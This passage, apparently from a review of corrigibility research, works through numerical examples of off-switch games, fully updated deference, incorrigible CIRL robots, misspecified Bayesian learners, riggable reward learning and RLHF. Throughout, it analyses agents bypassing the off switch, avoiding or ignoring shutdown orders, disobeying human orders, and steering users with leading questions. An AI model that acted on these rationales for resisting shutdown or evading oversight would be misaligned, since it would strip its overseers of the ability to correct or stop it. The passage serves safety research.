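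If the assistant asks first and the user says no, its belief falls to 74 per cent. It then values the change at −3.5, so it leaves the booking alone. Before asking, it expects an unwanted change with probability 0.016, no change with probability 0.248 and a wanted change with probability 0.736. It values this prospect at −20 + 0.984² × 20 + 0.736² × 10, or 4.78. It therefore prefers not to ask, even though asking carries no penalty. Deferring leads to the same outcomes, so it also prefers to bypass the switch.

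Not every cautious agent behaves like this. The risk-sensitive formula that Hansen and Sargent use is equivalent to maximising expected utility on a curved scale, so by that formula free information never leaves the agent worse off. The problem arises in theories that drop the independence axiom, which requires that adding the same possible outcome to two gambles never changes which one the agent prefers. Designers could avoid such theories, but Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk in this way and might want their assistants to be too.

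An agent may also doubt whether it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable for many problems, and a capable agent would probably know that its methods can fail. Suppose the flight assistant is 95 per cent sure and knows that it should change the booking even after a no. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would overreact to a no and leave the booking alone, it expects to lose 0.1 × 0.23 × 4.78 = 0.11 by asking. Neth reports that any chance of such a failure makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

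This doubt is a stronger reason not to ask than not to defer. If the user's answer takes effect automatically, the assistant doesn't have to interpret it correctly. At a belief of 0.7, an assistant that distrusts its own updating can still get the full 4.4 by deferring.

### A price on feedback, and more than one round

In the original game, consulting the human carries no penalty. If each consultation carries a penalty *c*, the robot should defer only when Δ is greater than *c*. Rob would accept a penalty of up to 8 when Alice's values range from −40 to 60, but only up to 0.5 when they range from −10 to 90. If Alice sets the penalty at 1, Rob books the hotel without consulting her in the second case, even if she never makes a mistake.

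Benavoli and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where a robot has no uncertainty about the human's utility, it never defers if it is penalised at all for sending messages, even when the human is perfectly rational. They conclude that people who want to keep the off switch should not penalise the robot for sending messages. However, interruptions take up the user's time even if the assistant's objective doesn't account for that time. An assistant with no penalty would consult its user about every choice that had the slightest chance of being wrong, and many users would stop reading the messages.

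The game also defines acting without consulting the human as bypassing the switch. A real assistant could book a hotel without asking and still stop as soon as its user told it to. A penalty for messages gives the assistant a reason to consult the user less often, but no reason to ignore an instruction to stop.

With more than one round, refusing an action is no longer the same as switching the robot off. Suppose the flight assistant has 20 other bookings to make, and the user presses "off" when it proposes the earlier flight. If the only choices are "go ahead" and "off", the assistant can take the press as a judgement on the flight alone. It then drops the flight change but keeps running, because it expects the other bookings to be useful.

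A third button, "not this, but carry on", can solve the problem. A user who objected only to the flight would press it, so pressing "off" is now evidence that the user doesn't want the other bookings either. This works only if the assistant trusts the user to pick the right button.

Several rounds also make the human's job harder. A user can judge one flight more reliably than a plan with 20 bookings, and the more mistakes the user makes, the less reason the assistant has to defer. Approving each booking separately keeps the judgements simple, but at a penalty of 0.5 per approval, 20 approvals carry a total penalty of 10. An assistant that weighs the mistakes against the penalties will consult the user about the doubtful bookings and make the others itself.

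### When each side knows something the other does not

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the assistant separate pieces of information. It keeps everything else favourable to deference, with a rational human, free feedback and a shared payoff.

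In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs.

| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
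|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the user has to decide without knowing what the code is for. On version 1.0 the average payoff from approving is −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so the user approves. The average payoff from always deferring, over all four combinations, is 1.

The assistant can do better by bypassing the off switch when it has the code for version 1.0 and running that code immediately, since the worst outcome is a harmless failure. It then defers only when it has the code for version 2.0, which could crash the computer. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average rises to 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. An assistant that never deferred would average only 1/2.

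Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. But giving the human more information does not always lead to more deference, as a second version of the example shows. This version has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

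| User's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to always defer and for the user to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the user can see the full number and the assistant still always defers, the average rises to 7/6. It rises further, to 4/3, if the assistant instead runs type A code without asking and defers only on type B.

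The user can now tell version 1.0, where type B code does serious damage, from version 1.1, where it works. This knowledge is most useful if the assistant never asks about type A code, because the user can then be sure that every request concerns type B.

If the assistant can report what it knows, it no longer has this reason to bypass the user. In the first example, a user who knew the type of code would decide correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. Partial communication is less dependable, and they construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message makes it go from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

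An assistant that bypasses the user in these examples is serving the user, since both share the same payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the user is still a concern because a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about. They prove that uncertainty and a rational human are not enough to guarantee deference, but say they don't know how often an assistant would have a good reason to bypass its user outside their examples.

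### Options that a person cannot rank

All these models assume that the human can always say whether one of two outcomes is better or both are equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who sometimes cannot. An employee deciding on a refund may care about both the shop's money and following its returns policy, but have no fixed rate for trading one off against the other. If the system for collecting preferences forces a choice, the employee may pick one option today and the other tomorrow.

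A robot that assumes a single scale of value would treat these reversals as mistakes. Suppose a user cannot rank the options in 20 per cent of cases and picks one at random, but is always right in the other cases. The robot would count half of the random choices as errors and estimate an error rate of 10 per cent. At a belief of 0.95, the flight assistant's limit is 9.5 per cent, so it would not defer, even though the user has made no mistakes.

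Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that neither option is better, and having the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. They showed in an earlier paper that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning no other option is clearly better. This guarantee is weaker than before, because the robot may also be unable to rank its own options. They expect a robot learning several utility functions to be more uncertain and defer more often, but they do not prove it.

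They also propose giving an instruction to shut down strict priority over the task, so that no gain on the task could justify ignoring the instruction. The assistant would obey because of this ranking, however certain it was about the user's preferences, so a refusal would hold even if the assistant were 95 per cent sure that the refusal was a mistake. Agrawal and colleagues mention other work that ranks objectives in a similar way to prove guarantees for games with several steps.

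### Several agents and one switch

Two agents that would each defer alone may both stop deferring when they work together. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by a different agent, and a marketing manager who can stop either one. If both run, the firm gives 40 per cent of its budget to the first and 60 per cent to the second, so their combined value is 0.4U₁ + 0.6U₂. Each agent's belief has a mean of 0.48 for its own campaign and −0.48 for the other. All the beliefs are normal with variance 1, and the manager has β = 1.

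If the other campaign is off, each agent gets 0.49 by deferring and 0.48 by acting, so it defers. But if the second agent launches its campaign, the first agent expects −0.18 from deferring and −0.10 from acting. Launching its own campaign prevents the manager from running only the second one, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons in the same way, and the only stable outcome in which neither agent chooses at random is that both launch without consulting the manager.

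The threshold for a single agent explains why. If the second campaign is already running, the first agent's decision adds 0.4U₁ − 0.4U₂ to the total. The agent's belief about this difference has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. With β = 1, it should defer only if the mean is at most half the variance, or 0.16, so it should not defer here. When the agent is alone, the mean is 0.48, which is below the limit of 0.5. The shared budget slightly lowers the expected gain from acting, but it reduces the agent's uncertainty about that gain much more, which weakens the reason to defer.

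If the value of running both campaigns were U₁ + U₂, the other agent's choice would not affect this comparison. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this additive case, agents that defer when alone also defer together, however many there are. But even a small departure from additivity can matter. If running both campaigns adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 for its own campaign has an effective mean of 0.55, above its limit of 0.5.

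The advertising example depends on the agents holding opposite views of the two campaigns, and each agent, when acting alone, prefers deferring by only 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining payoffs. In their model, the agents move at the same time, cannot talk to each other and never revise their beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication or taking turns might help agents coordinate on deferring, and that designers could divide tasks so that payoffs are close to additive.

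The original game is limited, even with a single robot and a perfectly rational human, because the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it can from that source, and then decide for itself.

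## When deference ends: learned preferences and wrong models

A single approval can end the flight assistant's deference. At a belief of 0.7, with a user who answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, the assistant proposes the change, and a yes raises its belief to 0.903. If the same choice comes up next month and the user's preferences have not changed, changing the flight at once is worth 7.10 and deferring is worth 6.84, so the assistant makes the change without asking.

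Deference can also end while the assistant is still unsure. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Suppose a user takes the earlier flight on every business trip, either because they like arriving early or because their employer insists. The two explanations predict different choices for holidays, but no number of business trips will show which is right. If the assistant has to book a holiday flight and cannot ask, its belief is fixed, so it books the flight with the highest mean reward under that belief, however uncertain it remains.

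A LessWrong discussion, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, concludes that safety proposals based on uncertainty should probably refer instead to expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects its belief to move. This is more accurate, but an agent can expect to learn a lot that would change none of its decisions. The discussion also cites a theorem that the expected gain soon falls to zero as the agent follows its own policy.

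### Obedience over time

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied this decline with a robot that receives an order in every round and may disobey it. The reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, and θ is the list of weights. The human knows θ but sometimes gives a poor order, making the same kind of error as in the off-switch game. The robot decides what to do after hearing the order, so this is closer to asking than to deferring.

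The best robot in this game plans using the mean of θ given all the orders so far. With a reward linear in θ, it is a mean-reward planner. It has no reason to choose actions in order to learn about θ, because the rounds are independent and the next order arrives whatever it does.

On average, this robot never does worse than one that obeys every order, and it does better if the human makes mistakes. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots that used the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ obeyed less as they learned, until they followed an order only if it was the best action. Humans who made more mistakes eventually gained more from such a robot, but they had to wait longer because their orders revealed less about θ.

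If the robot's model is right, this loss of obedience is not a problem, because a robot that knows what its owner wants should ignore an order given by mistake. But an observer can't easily tell this robot apart from one that has confidently learned the wrong preferences.

### The option of learning first

An agent that expects to become confident later may resist correction now. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this argument with an AI that thinks three utility functions are equally likely to be the right one. No outcome is nearly best for all three. The AI believes that the humans know which is right and would pursue it fairly well themselves.

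The AI starts to favour U₁, and its programmers walk towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50 per cent each. It can now pursue any one of the three functions, pursue the average of the two that remain, or shut down and leave matters to the humans. It prefers shutdown if

½U₂(u) + ½U₃(u) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃).

Here u is the outcome the AI would reach by maximising the average, and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes the humans would achieve if U₂ or U₃ were right. Suppose the AI can score 100 on either function but then scores 0 on the other, and no compromise averages more than 50. If the humans would score 60 on whichever function is right, the AI shuts down, because it can expect at most 50 by acting itself. The humans would do better on average, despite being less capable, because they know which function to aim for.

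Arbital then adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids shutdown, gathers all the evidence it can and optimises the result. If the AI expects to identify the right function with probability *r*, this option is worth 100*r*, which is better than shutdown when *r* is above 0.6.

The argument for shutdown therefore depends on an AI that foresees the humans acting on their knowledge but does not foresee acquiring that knowledge itself. A mean-reward planner would carry on, which it values at 50, because it ignores the link between what is right and what the humans would do, and so values shutdown at only 30. A full Bayes-adaptive planner takes the sixth option. The option-value argument for waiting in the joint-ticket example here favours resisting shutdown, because the AI cannot reverse it.

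The sixth option is best only under several assumptions. The AI must be able to avoid shutdown at little loss and still collect good evidence, although people who have just failed to switch a machine off may not answer its questions frankly. Once informed, it must also outperform the humans. The humans' value of 60 should include whatever they could achieve with a repaired successor, and if that raised it to 95, *r* would have to exceed 0.95. Finally, none of the candidate functions can include a large penalty for defiance itself. If each subtracted 41 for defying the humans, the sixth option would be worth at most 59, less than the humans' 60.

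Arbital argues that designers would undermine the original argument if they tried to remove the option by making the AI believe that it cannot learn which function is right. The AI defers only if the humans' behaviour depends on the right function, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If their behaviour does not depend on it, the AI has no reason to defer and averages over the remaining uncertainty.

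### Russell's reply

The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this problem between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell applied the off-switch argument to the sixth option, "keep observing". He argued that this is one more action the AI can propose, and unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI does better by letting the humans refuse it. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He argued that because the AI can foresee that point, it will protect itself in the meantime.

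We can test both positions with the figures above. Suppose the AI expects to learn for certain which function is right and proposes to keep learning, but the humans refuse. Learning is worth 100 and shutdown 60 under both remaining candidates, so the AI can only interpret the refusal as a mistake, and it carries on learning.

Suppose the AI also assigns a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that its way of learning about people is defective and will lead to an outcome worth −1,000, and that the humans can see this. If the humans give the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time, one refusal raises the probability of a defect to 72 per cent, and the AI shuts down. If the probability starts at 0.01 per cent instead, one refusal raises it only to about 0.5 per cent, and the AI continues. A second, independent refusal would raise it to 19 per cent, enough to make the AI shut down, provided that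 the humans can still refuse. If the probability starts at zero, no number of refusals will change it.

Russell objected that the Institute's argument assumes an absurd prior, such as one on which people certainly want paperclips and only the colour is in doubt. Yudkowsky thought that every rule anyone knows how to write down will settle on an average far from what people value. Russell is right about an AI that gives its own failure a reasonable prior probability, and Yudkowsky is right about one that leaves that possibility out. Astral Codex Ten similarly describes the disagreement as being about whether the AI could end up with a model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

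Russell also argued that a small error would be tolerable, because people who got 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had would probably still be much better off than by their own efforts. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion would accept an AI that maximised expected utility under a sound distribution, even if it prevented shutdown, and called the result "aligned but not corrigible", where corrigible means open to correction by its operators. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule could produce a good outcome, but pointed out that it would not make the AI accept shutdown, which matters if the rule is wrong. Russell's 99.9 per cent is the share of value left after the AI has optimised, and a designer cannot infer that share from the size of the mistake in the program.

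### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which one wrong sign is enough to make a useful system harmful. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. The robot in the example chooses between action *a*, worth 2 − 52θ to the human, and action *a*′, worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so *a* is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action.

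In 90 per cent of cases, the robot has the correct formula. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer's error has changed it to 2 + 52θ, and the robot's model does not allow for this error. The faulty robot values *a* at 2 or 54, depending on θ. Both are more than 1, so it chooses *a* whatever the human recommends and whatever it believes about θ.

In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. Each of these cases has a loss of 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The human can never gain more than 2 in the remaining cases, so the total is negative whatever orders the human gives. The best orders give a total of about −1.05.

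Adding a shutdown button does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. After choosing *a*, the faulty robot reaches a state where the human can order it to shut down, which has a value of 0. The robot still expects a value of 2 or 54 from continuing, so it ignores the order.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The human can now always recommend *a*′ and order a shutdown if the robot takes *a* anyway. Under this policy, a working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. A human who followed it only when θ was 1, and let the robot take *a* when θ was 0, would average 1.45.

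The hard-coded button fails if the robot can avoid the state in which the human can press it. The faulty robot avoids that state because it expects that the human might order a shutdown. One remedy is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes the working robot shut down too, so nobody benefits. Another is to give the robot, when it shuts down, the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as spare parts from the shutdown mechanism.

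The example is designed to fail, with a rare error and a very large loss, so it provides little evidence of how often real systems would ignore their operators. It does show that the off-switch theorem depends on the robot's beliefs about the reward being correct, apart from the uncertainty it accounts for.

Carey's faulty robot would follow the human's recommendation if it had a little doubt about its own formula. Suppose it considers it possible that the formula has the wrong sign, and that the human picks the wrong action once in 200 times. Under 2 + 52θ, the human would recommend *a*′ only by mistake, but *a*′ is the correct recommendation under 2 − 52θ with θ equal to 1. If the robot started with a probability of more than about 0.5 per cent that the sign was wrong, it would follow the recommendation. Carey responds that designers would have to anticipate every error that could matter,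 and that Bayesian reasoning over all of them is intractable. The paper therefore recommends a shutdown module small enough for its designers to verify, and that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong.

### When the truth has no prior probability

More evidence cannot correct a belief that gives the truth a probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out a result that Berk published in 1966. As data accumulate, the belief concentrates on whichever available hypothesis is closest to the truth. Closeness here means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence,

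K = Σ P(*o*) log [ P(*o*) / P(*o* | θ) ],

where P(*o*) is the true probability of an observation and P(*o* | θ) the probability that the hypothesis gives it. A richer set of hypotheses does not remove the problem if it still leaves out the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters.

Suppose the flight assistant considers only two kinds of user, those who always want the earlier flight and those who never do. Its actual user wants it on work trips, which are 60 per cent of the total, but not on holidays. The assistant asks before each trip, and the user answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, so the user says yes on 56 per cent of trips. The assistant expects an "always" user to say yes on 80 per cent of trips and a "never" user on 20 per cent. The divergence between the actual and expected answers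 is 0.15 for "always" and 0.31 for "never", so the assistant's belief moves towards "always".

After 50 trips, there would typically be six more yeses than noes, which raises the belief from 70 to 99.99 per cent. The assistant then stops asking and changes every flight. This is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 per trip, which is worse than leaving every booking alone. All 50 answers were honest, and the assistant updated correctly on each. The missing hypothesis causes both the loss and the confidence that ends the assistant's deference.

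The agent's actions can also affect which wrong hypothesis it settles on. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) covers learners whose actions determine the data they see, so the closest model depends on how often they take each action. An assistant that asked only about work trips would hear yes 80 per cent of the time, exactly as the "always" hypothesis predicts, and would have no evidence that the hypothesis was wrong.

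The assistant that asks about every trip has evidence of its mistake but doesn't use it. A user who always wanted the earlier flight would say no about 10 times in 50, but this user says no about 22 times. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so it doesn't show that all of them predict badly. A separate check of how well the best hypothesis fits the data would show this.

### Missing and surplus features

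Milli and colleagues built a check of this kind after testing robots whose list of reward features was wrong. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right list, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

A small example illustrates the second result. Three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the robot thinks the reward is some weighted sum of the two numbers. The third action is best if the sum of the weights is positive, and the first is best if it is negative. The second is never the only best choice. A human who orders the second action may have a good reason that the features don't capture, but the robot has no hypothesis under which the order makes sense, so it disobeys.

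Their check relies on a property of the maximum-likelihood estimate. If some value of θ makes an order the best action, a robot that plans on the value of θ that best explains the order will follow it (given a suitable cap on the size of the weights). The robot proceeds as follows:

1. Obey every order for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Take each of those orders separately, as if it were the first, and work out whether the robot would have followed it.
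3. If the answer is nearly always yes, begin acting on the estimate of θ. Otherwise keep obeying.

With ten rounds of obedience at the start, robots whose models were missing features did better than without the check, and robots with the right features did just as well as before. The maximum-likelihood robot also has the advantage that it takes the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is, while the mean-reward planner, which also relies on a prior, may act differently. This favors the cruder estimate, though elsewhere planning on a single likely value made agents reckless.

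Carey shows how the check can miss an error. Suppose a robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the human repeatedly choose the good one, predicts every choice correctly and passes the check, but then takes over and performs the bad one.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that some error in the model of human behaviour is unavoidable, and examines whether a small error in that model leads to a proportionally small error in the inferred reward. It did not in the flight example, where a user's one exception to a simple rule was enough to make the assistant's bookings worse than making none.

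### Influencing what it learns

So far, the user's answers have revealed preferences that already existed. In some designs, the answer instead determines what the agent will count as reward, so the agent may seek the answer that is easiest to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker would be worth 10 and becoming a doctor 1, and the chosen parent's answer determines which career is rewarded. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother. It would still ask her if doing so carried a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, because the remaining 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father.

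A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward it expects to learn. Ordinary Bayesian learning about a fixed θ is not riggable, because the average of the possible new beliefs always equals the current one. Being uninfluenceable is a stricter condition than being unriggable. It requires that the answer the agent gets only reveals a fact about the world that the agent cannot change.

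The flight assistant shows the practical difference when it chooses between a neutral question and a leading one about saving two hours. The neutral question gets a yes 62 per cent of the time. The leading question gets a yes from 95 per cent of users who want the change and 78 per cent of those who do not, or 90 per cent overall. If a yes makes the change worth 10, the leading question is worth 9 and the neutral one 6.2. An assistant that treats a yes as evidence, and correctly models the effect of leading questions, values the leading question at 1.97 and the neutral one at 4.4. It has no incentive to manipulate the user, but if its model of the user were wrong about leading questions, it could manipulate them unintentionally by choosing one.

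Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid containing the two parents, some money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as the truth and compared a standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose reward was whatever the mother would say under a fixed default policy. The table gives the value of the best policy for each agent.

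| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Value it expects | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent avoids asking because it knows that both parents would say "doctor". Until it asks, its goal is half banker and half doctor, and half of the banker's reward is worth more than all of the doctor's. An answer would change the agent's goal, whereas in Good's theorem an answer only improves the choice of action.

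The counterfactual method works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. Writing its own message would give the agent no information about what that person would have written. But the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to correct an agent after switching it on.

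### Deference as a separate priority

Deference can come from how an agent's objectives are weighted, rather than from uncertainty about preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives, in descending order of weight: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain in the task can make up for a failure to defer.

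In the one-round version, the agent scores +1 for deferring and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. Flight payoffs are at most 20 in size, so if the task has a weight of 1, Nayebi's conditions require a weight of more than 80 on deference. Changing the flight without asking therefore scores more than 160 lower on deference than asking does, while the two possible outcomes for the user differ by only 30. The assistant proposes the change even if it is 99.99 per cent sure the user wants it, and it accepts a refusal. This holds even if its model of the user's preferences is badly wrong.

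The user loses some of the benefit of the assistant's knowledge, because the assistant now accepts refusals that it rightly thinks are mistakes. If the assistant had only this one action to propose, it would also have to propose it at a belief of 20 per cent, when it expects the change to be bad. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and that there is still little evidence that such problems could lead to catastrophe. People also have limited time for approvals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses this difficulty directly by studying when to use scarce human oversight, rather than what the human wants.

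Nayebi proves that obedience and benefit are independent, so an agent can defer faithfully and still do harm on average. A benefit is guaranteed only if the human stops the agent whenever stopping is better in expectation, and being switched off is not itself harmful on average. A user who approves a fifth of unwanted flights does not meet the first condition. The agent still defers when the user makes such errors, but it is no longer guaranteed to do them any good.

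The guarantee for tasks with many rounds is much weaker than the one for a single round. It allows for errors in the learned objectives, provided certain safety margins are large enough. One of these margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum of the weights is more than four times the fourth weight. The theorem requires the margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times that sum, which is possible only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, so the agent must weight the next step less than a ninth as much as the current one. The bound on failures also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.1, five rounds multiply it by about 11,000.

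A simple bonus for being switched off would not have the same effect, since the agent might then press the button itself, as with Carey's large reward for shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues also conclude, from the theory of preferences, that the value of shutting down has to depend on whether the human has asked for it. Their strict priority applies only after such an instruction. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to.

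Other proposals also do not rely on uncertainty about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for modifying any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. The paper argues that the off-switch result only helps with an agent that is already trying to serve a human's utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a design by Elliott Thornley in which the agent has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. The paper also reports Paul Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make deference stable.

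With a separate priority for deference, designers no longer need a prior that includes everything people might care about, but they do need the agent to recognise an instruction to stop and to leave the switch alone. This is close to Carey's small, verified module, except that Nayebi expects designers to learn the objectives from data. For a language model, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability the model gives to a stop signal, and task performance with an ordinary reward model trained on human feedback. An error in the reward model would then be less dangerous than an error in the measure of deference, because only the second could lead the agent to ignore a refusal.

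## Reward models learned from human feedback

The ordinary reward model in Nayebi's proposal would come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat assistants. Developers ask people to compare responses, fit a neural network to the answers, and train the assistant to produce responses that the network scores highly. They don't list possible values of θ. In its usual form, RLHF is certainty-equivalent planning, even though developers collect many thousands of human judgements.

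### From comparisons to a policy

The training has three stages:

1. Compare. People see a prompt *x* and two responses, and choose the response they prefer.
2. Fit. A network, the reward model, learns to give each response *y* a score r(*x*, *y*) that predicts these choices.
3. Optimise. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model.

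The second stage usually relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The probability that a person prefers *y* to *y*′ is

P(*y* ≻ *y*′ | *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(*x*, *y*) − r(*x*, *y*′)])).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. The error-prone human in the off-switch game follows the same curve. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward-model methods from ETH Zurich, sets out the usual training rule, which minimises the average of −log P over the choices people made, where P is the model's probability for each choice. This gives a maximum-likelihood estimate. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would not change the fit.

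In the third stage, the algorithm maximises

E[r(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the original model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. (Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and has nothing to do with human error.) Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known solution, in which the probability of each response is proportional to π_ref(*y* | *x*) e^(r(*x*, *y*)/β). If the original model produces two responses equally often and one scores 2 points higher, the best policy produces that one 88 per cent of the time with β = 1, and 98 per cent with β = 0.5.

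### Why this is certainty-equivalent planning

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) points out that standard training yields only a point estimate of the reward, with no measure of its uncertainty. The third stage uses that estimate as if it were correct. Once deployed, the assistant has no explicit belief about which reward function is right, and nothing a user tells it changes the reward model.

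Averaging over many plausible reward models would not change this by itself. The KL penalty depends on the policy but not on the reward, so the mean-reward equivalence still holds. With a fixed belief, training on the average score gives the same policy as training on the objective averaged over the whole belief.

The usual estimate can also differ from the mean reward. Suppose many people compare "change the flight" with "leave it alone", and 60 per cent choose the change because they would want it. The fitted score for changing the flight is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so training pushes the assistant towards the change. But the change is worth +10 to the people who want it and −20 to the others, so its mean reward is −2. The comparisons record which option each person prefers but not how strongly, so the reward model gives the higher score to the action that a planner using the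 most likely θ would choose.

A chat assistant can adapt to what its user said earlier in the conversation without an explicit belief about the user's preferences. Whether it learns to ask questions depends on how raters judge them. *AssistanceZero* notes that RLHF comparisons usually cover conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. If raters judge a question about the flight only by its immediate effect, it is worth −0.5 because it interrupts the user, while changing the flight is worth +1 on average at a belief of 0.7. If they also consider what the assistant could do with the answer, the question is worth 3.9.

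In the second case, the raters have done the Bayes-adaptive calculation themselves, and an ordinary reward model can pass the result on to the policy. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work that builds this calculation into the data by basing preferences on simulated later turns of the conversation. An assistant trained this way may ask good questions in conversations like those in its training data, but it cannot recalculate a question's value if the stakes or the user's reliability change.

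### What a Bayes-adaptive version needs

A Bayes-adaptive version of RLHF needs four things:

- **A calibrated belief over rewards.** Of all the preferences that the system predicts with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent should turn out to be right.
- **A way to query people.** The system must be able to get an answer, or at least observe a reaction, before it commits.
- **A model of how people answer.** Without one, the system cannot compute the belief that each answer would produce.
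- **Planning that anticipates the answers.** The system must take account of them when it chooses its present action.

The table applies this list to the main methods in use.

| Method | Belief over rewards | Queries | Model of answers | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | None, only one estimate | Before training only | Bradley–Terry | None for future answers |
| Several reward models, or one with error bars | Approximate | None added | Bradley–Terry | None for future answers |
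| Conservative scoring | Approximate, used to lower scores | None added | Bradley–Terry | None for future answers |
| Active preference learning | Approximate | Chosen by the system during training | Usually Bradley–Terry | Usually one question ahead |
| Queries during a task | Approximate | Chosen by the system while it acts | Similar to Bradley–Terry | Usually one question ahead |
| Large assistance games | Learned by a network | No questions, but the system watches the person | Learned from human play | Many steps ahead |

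### Estimating the uncertainty

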